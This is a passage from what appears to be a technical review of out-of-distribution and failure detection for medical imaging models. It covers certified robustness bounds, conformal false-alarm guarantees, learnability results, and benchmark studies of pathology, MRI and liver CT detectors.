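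*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses "certified" in another sense, to describe rules for which new cases a detector may learn from while in use, together with a statistical limit on false alarms. Readers of a manufacturer's claim therefore need to know what the certificate bounds, and for which inputs.

### How far 0.01 reaches in a scan

An ℓ∞ certificate with ε = 0.01 holds for any change that keeps every pixel within 0.01 of its listed value, whatever the cause. Rounding pixel values to 256 grey levels qualifies, because it moves each by at most 0.002. So does a deliberate alteration that stays within the limit. Changes that matter in a hospital are usually much larger:

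| Change | Example | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or camera | Image 5% brighter, pixel at 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Motion | One-pixel shift across an edge from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Implant | Metal clip that brightens 100 pixels by 0.5 | 0.5 |

These invented examples are mild. Even so, the clip's change is fifty times larger than the ℓ∞ certificate allows, and its ℓ2 distance, √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, is far beyond any radius in DISTRO's experiments. Ordinary noise is also enough to exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. If a CT scan is scaled so that 400 units of density run from 0 to 1, that limit is 4 units. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 units would change more than two-thirds of the voxels by more than that, so a second scan of the same patient a minute later would fall outside the first scan's certificate.

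When Meinke and colleagues tripled ProoD's radius to 8/255, the guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-100 images fell only from 46.1% to 39.2%, but a radius of eight grey levels would still not cover any of the three changes in the table. It might be better to define the set differently, for instance as every rotation up to five degrees or every brightness change up to 10%. ProoD's design allows this in principle, though Meinke and colleagues note that other kinds of change would need a method beyond interval bound propagation.

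A developer could collect photographs of a retinal disease that was absent from the model's training data and certify each one, but the proof would cover only near-copies of those photographs. The next patient with the disease would have blood vessels in different places, so that patient's image would lie far outside every certified radius. Testing is needed to find out whether the detector generalises well enough to flag it.

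For a faint early lesion, a strong guarantee may be undesirable. Suppose the lesion changes no pixel by more than 0.01. The same eye without the lesion then lies within the radius, so any cap on confidence also applies to the healthy image. A detector guaranteed to flag every image within the radius will therefore flag the healthy eye too. The developer can avoid this only by choosing a smaller radius or giving up the guarantee for such lesions.

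These certificates also don't cover false alarms. GOOD and ProoD prove nothing about small changes to familiar images, which might cause the detector to flag a good scan. Meinke and colleagues left this out deliberately, because protecting familiar images usually lowers a classifier's accuracy. The omission is reasonable in a study of missed alarms, but a hospital would have to measure false alarms separately.

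Finally, the guaranteed AUC is an average over the images in a test set. The bound for each image is proved, but the average could differ on another sample of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise contrast their guarantees for individual images with earlier work on guaranteed detection rates for whole distributions. A hospital needs the second kind of guarantee to limit the share of next year's patients whose scans the detector gets wrong, and that guarantee depends on assumptions about how those patients resemble the ones already seen.

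## Guarantees on error rates and the assumptions behind them

A guarantee about next year's patients must be statistical, because nobody can compute bounds for scans that do not exist yet. Conformal outlier detection gives such a guarantee for false alarms, using any score s(x) and assuming nothing about the network or the shape of the score distribution. It does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses, and such a limit would require information that hospitals seldom have.

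### Ranking a new scan among 199 others

A hospital first sets aside n acceptable scans that played no part in training the detector. The detector scores these calibration scans and compares each new scan with them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard formula. For a score that rises as scans become more unusual, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scans that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

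With 199 calibration scans and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a scan if p(x) is at most 0.05. This happens when nine or fewer calibration scans are at least as extreme as the new one, because the numerator of p(x) is then at most 10 and the denominator is 200.

The proof assumes that the new scan and the calibration scans are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 200 scans is equally likely. Independent scans from one unchanging population meet this condition. The new scan is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 200, and the detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10/200, or 5%, and ties between scores can only lower it.

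The number of calibration scans determines how strict the false alarm limit can be. With 199 scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. A hospital that wanted a limit of 0.1% would need at least 999 scans.

Some papers call a score a "certificate" without proving an error rate for it. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) estimate the joint probability of an input and the model's prediction, and test this score on tasks including brain tumour segmentation. The score tracked prediction errors closely, but the threshold they used, 1.5 standard deviations below the median of 32 training samples, has no proven error rate. They note that conformal methods could supply one.

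### One hospital has one calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital draws one set and keeps using it, so its long-run false alarm rate can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues explain that this rate follows a Beta distribution, which is Beta(10, 190) for 199 calibration scans and a 5% limit. About one hospital in 20 would have a rate of 7.8% or more. With 1,999 scans, that threshold falls to 5.8%.

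With a stricter rule, which flags a scan only when at most four of the 199 calibration scans are as extreme, a hospital can be 95% confident that its own false alarm rate is below 5%. The average false alarm rate falls to 2.5%, but the detector catches fewer OOD inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that a detector's measured false positive rate and AUROC depend on which finite test dataset the researchers used. It proposes versions of both metrics that account for this.

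### Why the proof does not cover missed inputs

The calculation uses only acceptable scans, so the same guarantee holds for a useful detector and for one that ignores the image and returns a random number. The random detector would raise false alarms on 5% of acceptable scans, as the theorem guarantees, but it would also flag only 5% of OOD scans and miss the other 95%.

A bound on misses requires information about the inputs that the detector should catch, and labelled examples are the most direct source. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reviews methods that use held-out examples of one class to choose a threshold that limits errors on that class. In an eye clinic, staff could collect 199 slit-lamp photographs and have the detector accept an image only if at most nine of those photographs have scores equal to or below the image's score. By the same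 ranking argument, the chance of accepting a new slit-lamp photograph would then be at most 5%. The bound covers only slit-lamp photographs like those in the collection. It doesn't cover diseases for which nobody has collected examples, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

### Estimating misses from an unsorted archive

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed how to bound misses without labelling the novel inputs. Their method requires a clean set of familiar inputs, an unsorted set from routine use, and either the share of novel inputs in the unsorted set, α, or an upper limit on it.

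Let F be the share of a group that scores at or below the threshold, so that the detector accepts it. The unsorted set is a mixture, so

F_mixed = (1 − α) × F_clean + α × F_novel

F_novel = [F_mixed − (1 − α) × F_clean] / α

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which its estimate of the miss rate, F_novel, stays within the target. Suppose 5% of an archive is novel, and a threshold accepts 97% of the clean set and 92.65% of the archive. The estimated miss rate is (0.9265 − 0.95 × 0.97) / 0.05, or 10%. If chance raised the archive's acceptance rate by half a percentage point, to 93.15%, the estimate would double to 20%.

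Dividing by α magnifies every sampling error, so the data required grows roughly as 1/α². The table applies Liu and colleagues' theorem to a hospital that wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 percentage points above the algorithm's target.

| Share of novel inputs | Sufficient number of scans in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 5% | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 35 million |

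Liu and colleagues found these numbers fairly pessimistic, but in their simulations the algorithm still missed its detection target when the sets were small. With a target of 98% and 1% novel inputs, it caught an average of 71% of the novel inputs when each set had 100 inputs, and 93% when each had 10,000. With 20% novel inputs, it caught 97% when each set had 1,000.

An upper limit on α keeps the guarantee valid as long as novel inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones, but a loose limit can cause many more false alarms. On six benchmark datasets, overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

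The method also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the archive. This is reasonable for misrouted files, which probably look much the same from year to year, but not for a disease that reaches the region later or for deliberately altered images. The familiar scans in the archive must also match the clean set. If the archive contains good scans from a new scanner, the formula attributes the whole difference to novel inputs and gives a wrong miss rate.

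### What no detector can learn

A better algorithm cannot always remove the need for such assumptions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several settings, no algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever the OOD inputs turn out to be.

One obstacle to guaranteeing error rates is that listed and unlisted diseases can look the same. Suppose some fundus photographs could show either early diabetic retinopathy or an unlisted disease. Flagging them causes false alarms and accepting them causes misses, so the better choice depends on how common the unlisted disease is, which can't be estimated from training data that exclude it.

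In an extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could belong to both groups. For ordinary fully connected networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that a theorem about training data growing without limit is little help to a hospital.

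Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and also gave a condition that avoids it. If every OOD input lies more than a known distance d from the in-distribution region, a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts an input only when it is within d of a training example will never accept an OOD input. False alarms become rarer as training examples fill the region. If the region also has a limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

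A chest X-ray sent to an eye model may well be far enough from every fundus photograph to leave a gap, and Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable for images with clearly different content and style. But an unlisted retinal disease can begin with a change too small to leave any gap, and nobody can measure the gap for a disease they haven't seen. Theory therefore supports a bound on misses for some far-OOD inputs, but the evidence for near-OOD inputs has to come from testing.

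### CalCErt and the reliability of confidence

Some systems defer cases on which the classifier has low confidence, so a guarantee about the confidence itself could be useful. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound calibration error, the gap between a classifier's average confidence and its accuracy, when images change slightly. Their method works on a finished classifier without retraining it. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and adds three terms for each bin:

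bound = observed gap + √[ln(2/0.05) / (2m)] + L × R

The second term allows for chance in a sample of m images. R is the largest permitted change to an image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and L is the most that confidence can change per unit of distance. Suppose a bin holds 200 images with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%, and L is 1. With R = 0.1, as in the experiments, the bound is 5 + 9.6 + 10, or about 25 percentage points. This radius is small, because changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image by one grey level gives a distance of 0.11.

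Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image tasks with four networks, three of them vision transformers, and five kinds of alteration, including deliberate attacks. Coverage here means the share of bins in which the measured gap stayed below the bound. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the validation images, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99 for the vision transformers, two to three times as high as for simpler methods.

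The bounds achieve this partly by being wide. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured gap by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points, depending on the alteration. Knowing that a stated confidence of 90% could be off by 40 points is of little use to a clinician.

The bound is also approximate because CalCErt uses the gradient at the original image, which gives the slope only at that point. A true Lipschitz constant limits how fast confidence can change anywhere within the radius. Softmax confidence is nearly flat close to 100%, so the slope there can understate how far confidence could fall. For example, a two-category classifier whose raw scores differ by 8 has a confidence of 99.97%. If an alteration of size 0.1 reduces that difference to 1, confidence falls by 27 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.2 points.

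The sampling term also has weaknesses. It accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not for an attack that lowers accuracy by changing the predicted category. If the gradient estimate holds, an attack cannot change the category in bins above 50% confidence, but it can in lower bins. Some bins also held so few images that Fillioux and colleagues used one sampling allowance for all of them.

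That term also assumes that validation and test images come from the same distribution. Coverage fell on three organ-recognition tasks where the distributions differed. For the vision transformers, it was often 0.6 or more, with a maximum of 0.93. For the fourth network, ResNet-18, it dropped from 0.95–0.99 to 0.23–0.57. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and a developer should treat its output as an estimate that needs testing at each hospital.

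### When the scanner or the patients change

A new scanner can break exchangeability with the calibration scans for every scan it produces. If it raises the scores so that 30% of good scans exceed the old threshold, the false alarm rate is 30%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, and scans can violate that assumption even when a clinician would find them acceptable.

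With a new scanner, the average false alarm rate cannot exceed 5% plus the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a similar bound for conformal prediction sets. But a hospital cannot estimate the distance without scans from the new scanner.

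Prediction sets are lists of possible diagnoses that should include the right one with a chosen probability. They depend on the same assumption, and they show how large the loss can be. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) used a 90% target for chronic kidney disease. The sets included the right answer for 97% of patients at first, but for only 22% to 25% in an outside population.

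Local recalibration can restore the guarantee. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three clinics. The classifiers' prediction sets met the target on new images from those clinics but missed it on images from two others. After recalibration with 1,000 images from the new clinics, the sets met the target there too.

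Recalibrating an OOD detector takes less work, because staff need only confirm that each scan is acceptable, not diagnose it. By the earlier calculation, 199 local scans restore the average limit of 5%, and about 2,000 keep most hospitals close to it. Staff must still check the scans, because if ten of the 199 are misrouted X-rays with very high scores, any image that scores below all ten will pass. That could include images of nearly every unseen retinal disease.

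Recalibrating the detector restores its false alarm rate but does not change the clinical model. Suppose the model makes many errors on images from a new scanner. Before recalibration, the detector flags 30% of those images, which is at least a sign of a problem. Afterwards it flags 5%, although the model makes as many errors as before. A hospital should therefore measure the model's accuracy on the new scanner before it recalibrates the detector.

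### Separate thresholds for scanners and patient groups

An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, so a hospital can give each group its own calibration set and threshold. The 5% limit then holds within each group, as long as its new scans are exchangeable with its calibration scans.

Limiting the false alarm rate within each group takes more calibration data. Four scanners and three age ranges make 12 groups, which need 2,388 calibration scans at 199 each. If a group makes up 1% of patients, collecting 199 of its scans means going through about 20,000. With 19 calibration scans, the detector can still meet a 5% limit on average by flagging only scans more extreme than all 19, but there is a 14% chance that the group's true false alarm rate is above 10%. With 18 or fewer, it can meet the limit only by never flagging anything.

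Small calibration groups have led to failures in experiments. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) used a separate calibration set for each image category. The detector did well with about 600 calibration images per category but failed on two collections with fewer than 1,400 training images in total. The paper suggests that the p-values there were too coarse.

Grouping also doesn't remove differences between hospitals. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), You, Ou and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals. They grouped patients by whether the record contained a particular measurement. With a logistic regression model, using a separate threshold for each group brought coverage in the worse-served group 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when the test hospitals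 were pooled, but only about 0.45 points closer on average when measured within each hospital. Pooling had let excess coverage at one hospital offset a shortfall at another. A manufacturer's multi-site average can hide the same problem, so a hospital should ask for results from each site.

The choice of calibration groups also matters. For another of You and colleagues' models, overall coverage was 89.5%, close to the 90% target, but the prediction sets included death for only 16% of the patients who died. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised that figure to 91%, but the prediction sets then included both survival and death for 64% of all patients.

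### Testing every day with the same calibration scans

The 5% limit applies to each scan, so a clinic that takes 200 acceptable scans a day should expect about ten false alarms. Every p-value also depends on the same calibration scans, so if the clinic happened to draw an unrepresentative set, its excess false alarms will continue until it recalibrates.

This dependence matters when a hospital combines many p-values to test whether a whole batch looks unusual. Fisher's test, a common way to do this, assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with large sets and three times as many new scans as calibration scans, a nominal 5% false alarm rate for the batch becomes 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. A clinic with 199 calibration scans and 200 patients a day would reach that ratio in three days. Bates and colleagues give a corrected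 test that accounts for the shared calibration scans.

Another option is to limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking a batch's p-values and comparing the k-th smallest with k × q / m, where q is the permitted share and m is the number of scans in the batch. Bates and colleagues proved that it remains valid when the scans share a calibration set, although again only on average over calibration sets. In a batch of 200 scans with q = 20%, a single unusual scan needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to be flagged. With 199 calibration scans, p-values cannot be that small, so the procedure would flag nothing unless at least five scans were extreme. With 999 calibration scans, it can flag a single scan. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, which makes it unsuitable for urgent scans.

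Repeated checks for population drift raise false alarms too. If a hospital runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Running each test at 5%/52, or just under 0.1%, keeps the yearly chance below 5%, but the hospital will take longer to detect real drift.

Refreshing the calibration set keeps it up to date, but reusing only scans that the detector accepted removes the highest scores and lowers the threshold. One such refresh of a large set raises the false alarm rate from 5% to almost 10%. The hospital should sample from all incoming scans and keep those that staff judge acceptable, including ones the detector flagged. Even then, the calibration set can shift gradually if a camera slowly deteriorates, so the hospital should also keep the original set for comparison.

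## From benchmark datasets to routine hospital scans

Most of the evidence on how many unfamiliar scans a detector misses comes from benchmarks built from public image collections. A few studies use scans from routine care and check whether the detector caught the clinical model's errors. Detectors that are good at spotting unfamiliar scans are often bad at catching the model's errors, and vice versa.

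### How researchers build a benchmark

Nobody has a ready-made collection of the unfamiliar images that hospitals receive. Researchers therefore train a clinical model on one public dataset, then treat images from that dataset as in-distribution and images from other datasets as OOD. A detector scores well if it can tell the datasets apart.

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides unfamiliar images into those unrelated to the task, those taken or prepared incorrectly, and those showing a condition absent from training. For a model of frontal chest X-rays, the unrelated images included everyday photographs and X-rays of bones. The incorrectly prepared ones included side views and children's X-rays, and the unseen conditions were four findings withheld from training, such as a collapsed lung. Many detectors identified the unrelated and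 incorrectly prepared images reasonably well, but none was significantly more accurate than guessing on the withheld findings.

In the larger and more recent *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod and colleagues combined 14 datasets into three benchmarks, each built around one classifier. The classifiers recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors, which developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it.

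To simplify the comparisons, the researchers excluded surgical frames in which the instrument covered less than 0.5% of the picture. They also excluded brain scans of people with intermediate cognitive decline, brain scans on which the skull-removal software had failed, and four groups of stroke scans with poor image quality. These exclusions make it easier to tell what caused a detector's score. But a hospital's model would receive such images, and they are probably among those it is most likely to get wrong.

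The in-distribution test sets are also small. All 427 valid frames in the surgical benchmark come from one operation, and the 251 valid cell images come from five slides. Any unusual lighting in that operation would affect every score on the surgical benchmark.

Some researchers create the shifts themselves, which can be even less realistic. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes two classifiers trained and validated on five "virtual centres", all made from one archive of tissue images, where they had AUROCs of 94% to 95%. On 1,264 images from other institutions, one classifier's AUROC was 58% and the other's was 50%, which is chance. These were cancer classifiers, but a detector tested only on virtual centres might also perform much worse on images from other institutions.

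### OpenMIBOOD's scores by type of shift

The table gives average AUROCs for six of the 24 detectors. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, while the ordinary Mahalanobis detector uses only the features just before the output. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features extend in directions where the training data hardly vary.

| Classifier | Shift | MDSEns | ViM | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Softmax confidence | Energy |
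|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Covariate | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Tumour cells | Near-OOD | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Tumour cells | Far-OOD | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Surgical instruments | Covariate | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Surgical instruments | Near-OOD | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
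| Surgical instruments | Far-OOD | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Brain MRI | Covariate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Brain MRI | Near-OOD | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Brain MRI | Far-OOD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

A detector that works well on one benchmark can fail on another. The nearest-neighbour distance separated brain scans with strokes or tumours from valid ones almost without error, but on the surgical videos it did little better than chance with near-OOD images and worse than chance with far-OOD ones.

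Far-OOD images were not always easier to detect. The surgical classifier has a "no instrument" category, and the far-OOD images include pictures of bowel polyps, nearly all without an instrument. The classifier put these pictures in that category with more confidence than it had on valid frames. The category was in a sense correct, but the pictures are still out of distribution because they do not show a gallbladder operation.

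Detectors based on the classifier's outputs did badly throughout. Their average AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.56 for tumour cells, 0.49 for surgical instruments and 0.52 for brain MRI. Detectors based only on internal features averaged 0.66, 0.71 and 0.92.

On ImageNet's everyday photographs, the order is roughly reversed, and output-based detectors tend to do better. The leading detector in an ImageNet ranking would therefore probably be a bad choice for medical images. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical near-OOD images and 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that medical images vary less and fall into fewer categories, so their features form tighter clusters.

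### What the best detector had learned to notice

MDSEns has by far the best average, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. In the tumour benchmark, the near-OOD images show other kinds of tumour, and most also come from a different scanner or laboratory. MDSEns had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the five sets where the equipment or staining changed too, but 0.72 and 0.74 on the two sets that shared the training images' scanner, institution and staining.

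The difference is larger still at a usable threshold, such as one that catches 95% of the OOD images. For the two tumour datasets with unchanged equipment, the false alarm rates at that threshold were 84% and 87%. Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR95 differently, but their figures for individual tumour datasets must be false alarm rates, because they are multiples of 1/251 and there were 251 valid images. A laboratory that wanted to catch nearly all slides of the wrong tumour type would therefore have to send most of its valid slides to a person as well.

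MDSEns uses the network's early layers, which respond to colours, edges and simple textures. A new scanner changes these features, but a new disease imaged on the same scanner may not. So in most of the benchmark results counted as recognising a new tumour, MDSEns seems to be responding to the change of equipment.

Detectors get higher covariate-shift scores for this behaviour. MDSEns had an AUROC of 0.99 or more for images of the original tumour type from two other scanners, and 1.00 for brain scans from a scanner withheld from training. These scores don't depend on whether the classifier was right about the images. If it was right, a hospital that bought the new scanner would have almost every scan flagged for no benefit.

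The surgical videos show the opposite case. Gutbrod and colleagues labelled smoke "medium" if the instrument was still clearly distinguishable. MDSEns could not separate these frames from smoke-free ones (AUROC 0.46), partly because the smoke was often away from the instrument. This counts as a poor result on the benchmark, but a surgeon would hardly want a warning when the instrument is plainly visible.

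The tuning also helped, because Gutbrod and colleagues set aside part of each near-OOD dataset to tune the detectors, then tested them on images from the same datasets. MDSEns needs such OOD examples to weight its layers. Cao and colleagues had used a stricter design, tuning each detector on a few OOD datasets and testing it on others. Their design is closer to a hospital's situation, because the developer cannot tune a detector on a disease or scanner that nobody anticipated.

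### Fifty brain scans and fifty other images

In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Gupta and Monga (2026) describe a web application that classifies MRI images as showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. They report that it detected OOD inputs with 99% accuracy in a test on 50 valid MRI images and 50 OOD images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures.

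The system first compares each image's red, green and blue values and rejects the image if they differ by 20 or more on average, since MRI images are grey. It then checks the remaining images with a Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. Because the colour check alone was 97% accurate, the test gives almost no information about whether the system can detect unseen brain diseases, which also appear in grey.

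The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The colour check wrongly rejected three of the 50 valid images (6%). Rejected images never reach the second stage, so the complete system should reject at least those three, but its reported false alarm rate is 2%, or one image. Gupta and Monga also say that grey images pass the colour check, yet the check caught every OOD image in a set that included X-rays.

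They call the benchmark preliminary and note that it lacks brain CT, ultrasound and damaged MRI images, which would be harder to detect. The sample is small even for the easy task. Even if the system caught all 50 OOD images, its true sensitivity could be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence.

Other studies report similar results on similarly easy inputs. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray system that was tested on 400 chest X-rays and 400 bone X-rays and caught all the bone X-rays. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports 97.5% accuracy in detecting side views sent to a model meant for frontal views. Hospitals do send models the wrong kind of image in both these ways, so the checks are useful, but it would be a mistake to quote such figures as measures of how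 well a system recognises unfamiliar patients.

### Pathology slides, from other organs to rare lung cancers

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of OOD images affects a detector's score. The study used more than 14,700 slides from five research consortia. In the main experiments, the clinical task is to distinguish the two most common types of lung cancer. The study's detector, ZIO, represents each type by averaging a text description with the features of one example slide. It then scores a new slide by its similarity to the nearer of the two averages.

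ZIO had an AUROC of almost 1.00 for slides with a different kind of stain and 0.99 for brain tumours. For cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas, which can closely resemble one of the lung cancers under a microscope, it had 0.95 to 0.99. Cancer of the womb lining was supposed to be an easier, far-OOD case, but the AUROC was 0.94, so cases that researchers consider far-OOD are not always easier to detect.

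A pathologist would worry more about unfamiliar disease in the lung itself. ZIO's AUROC was about 0.97 for lung tissue with non-cancerous conditions and 0.87 for rare lung cancers, on which the five strongest competing detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.80. ZIO improves on those detectors, but it is weakest on the patients whom a confident wrong answer would harm most, because the classifier would assign their rare cancer to one of two common types.

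A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss many out-of-distribution slides. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar lung cancers, ZIO also accepted 23% to 27% of breast cancer slides, depending on which consortium supplied them.

Results can depend on which consortium supplied the slides. Kahya and colleagues also built a version of ZIO that scores small patches of each slide. It distinguished colon cancer slides from the familiar lung slides with an AUROC of 0.81 when both came from the same consortium, but 0.92 and 0.96 when the colon slides came from two other consortia. The patch version may therefore have picked up differences in slide preparation as well as disease. The whole-slide version showed no such pattern, with AUROCs of 0.99 for colon slides from the same consortium and 0.97 and 0.99 for those from the other two.

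Kahya and colleagues point out that earlier pathology studies mostly used far-OOD slides, and that one of those studies found existing detectors generalised poorly to slides from outside institutions. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 0.960 for a more recent lung cancer system. According to its preprint, the OOD set was 698 slides of cancers from other organs, so the AUROC does not measure how the system would handle a rare lung cancer.

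### Scoring detectors by the model's errors

These benchmarks all label images by their source or content, but hospitals care more about whether the model's output is usable. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around that question in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*.

The experiments used five collections of three-dimensional scans and a simplified set of two-dimensional brain images. Most test sets differed from the training data in a realistic way. For example, the heart test set included scans from three manufacturers whose machines were absent from training. The kidney tumour set had no deliberate shift, but the model still failed on some of the scans in it.

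Their main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model outlines an organ in four scans with errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, where the error is one minus the Dice coefficient. A perfect detector ranks the outlines in that order, from most to least trustworthy. If the hospital keeps only the top-ranked scan, the average error is 0.05. If it keeps two, three or all four, the average is 0.075, 0.10 or 0.25. The mean of these four averages is 0.12, which approximates the area. If the detector instead ranked the worst outline second, the mean would double to 0.24, whereas swapping the two best outlines would raise it only to 0.13. The measure penalises a detector mainly for ranking outlines with serious errors as trustworthy, and it also improves when the model itself makes fewer such errors.

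The pairwise Dice score, a simple method, ranked best overall. Five networks each outline the organ, and the detector averages the Dice coefficient over the ten pairs of outlines. A low average suggests a failure. The other methods' rankings varied more between datasets, except for a variant that compares outlines produced by dropout.

How detectors rank depends on the labels used to score them. Zenk and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector was the best at recognising OOD scans on most datasets, but was not among the best at finding bad outlines. A developer who relied on the OOD ranking would have picked it and caught fewer of the errors that reach patients.

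Like other disagreement scores, pairwise Dice fails when the networks agree on a mistake. In one kidney scan, they all outlined tissue beyond the kidneys, so their average agreement stayed high and the detector missed the failure. Some prostate scans were taken with a coil in the rectum, and the training data included no scans with a coil. The networks outlined these scans very poorly, but they usually disagreed with each other, so the detector could still flag the poor outlines.

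A failure is even harder to detect when every network misses the structure. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) used disagreement between five networks to detect segmentation failures on CT and MRI scans from outside the training collections. The AUROC for detecting failures ranged from 0.92 to 0.94. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures caught 75% of the failures with one network design and 81% with the other. These figures exclude structures that the model did not outline at all, because without an outline there was no uncertainty to measure. There were 75 such failures for one design and 88 for the other.

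The number of failures also depends on how researchers define a failure. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a study of dental images, counted 110 failures among 500 outlines when it required a Dice coefficient of at least 0.60, and 343 when it required at least 0.80. Its detector's AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.84, but the share of flags that are correct would differ greatly between the two definitions.

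Pooling hospitals can also inflate a failure detector's measured performance. In an invented example, a model fails on 40 of 100 scans at one hospital and 2 of 100 at another. A detector that gives every scan from the first hospital the same high score, and every scan from the second the same low score, has a pooled AUROC of 0.79, but it does not separate good outlines from bad ones within either hospital. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) avoids this by ranking cases only against others from the same site.

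### A liver model already in use at a cancer centre

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on scans from routine care. The clinical model, which outlines the liver on CT scans, was already running on a research imaging platform at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Its developers had trained it on 2,840 scans, and its outlines averaged a Dice coefficient of 0.97 in an earlier evaluation.

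Bennett and colleagues collected liver CT studies from July to December 2024. They drew 400 patients for setting thresholds and another 400 for the internal test, with one scan each. The external test used 100 patients whose scans came from 69 sites in seven countries. No reference outlines existed, so two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated each of the model's test outlines from 1 (cannot reasonably be edited) to 5 (no edits needed). An outline counted as a failure if most raters gave it 3 or below, which meant that at least 10% of the slices showing the liver needed editing.

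By this standard, the model failed on 13 of the 400 internal scans and 5 of the 100 external ones. The most common error was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved cysts, tumours that had spread, a swollen stomach, or a blocked vein (surgeons sometimes block a vein before an operation to make part of the liver grow). Hospitals would want a liver outline for most of these patients, so a detector that rejected their scans only for being "unfamiliar" would prevent the software from being used where it is needed.

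Three of the detectors use the model's outputs: softmax confidence, energy, and softmax after temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant. The others use disagreement among the model's five networks. "Ensembling" measures how much their outputs vary, and Pairwise Dice compares their outlines by volume. Pairwise Surface DSC, which Bennett and colleagues introduced, computes the share of the outlines' surfaces that lies within 2 mm of each other.

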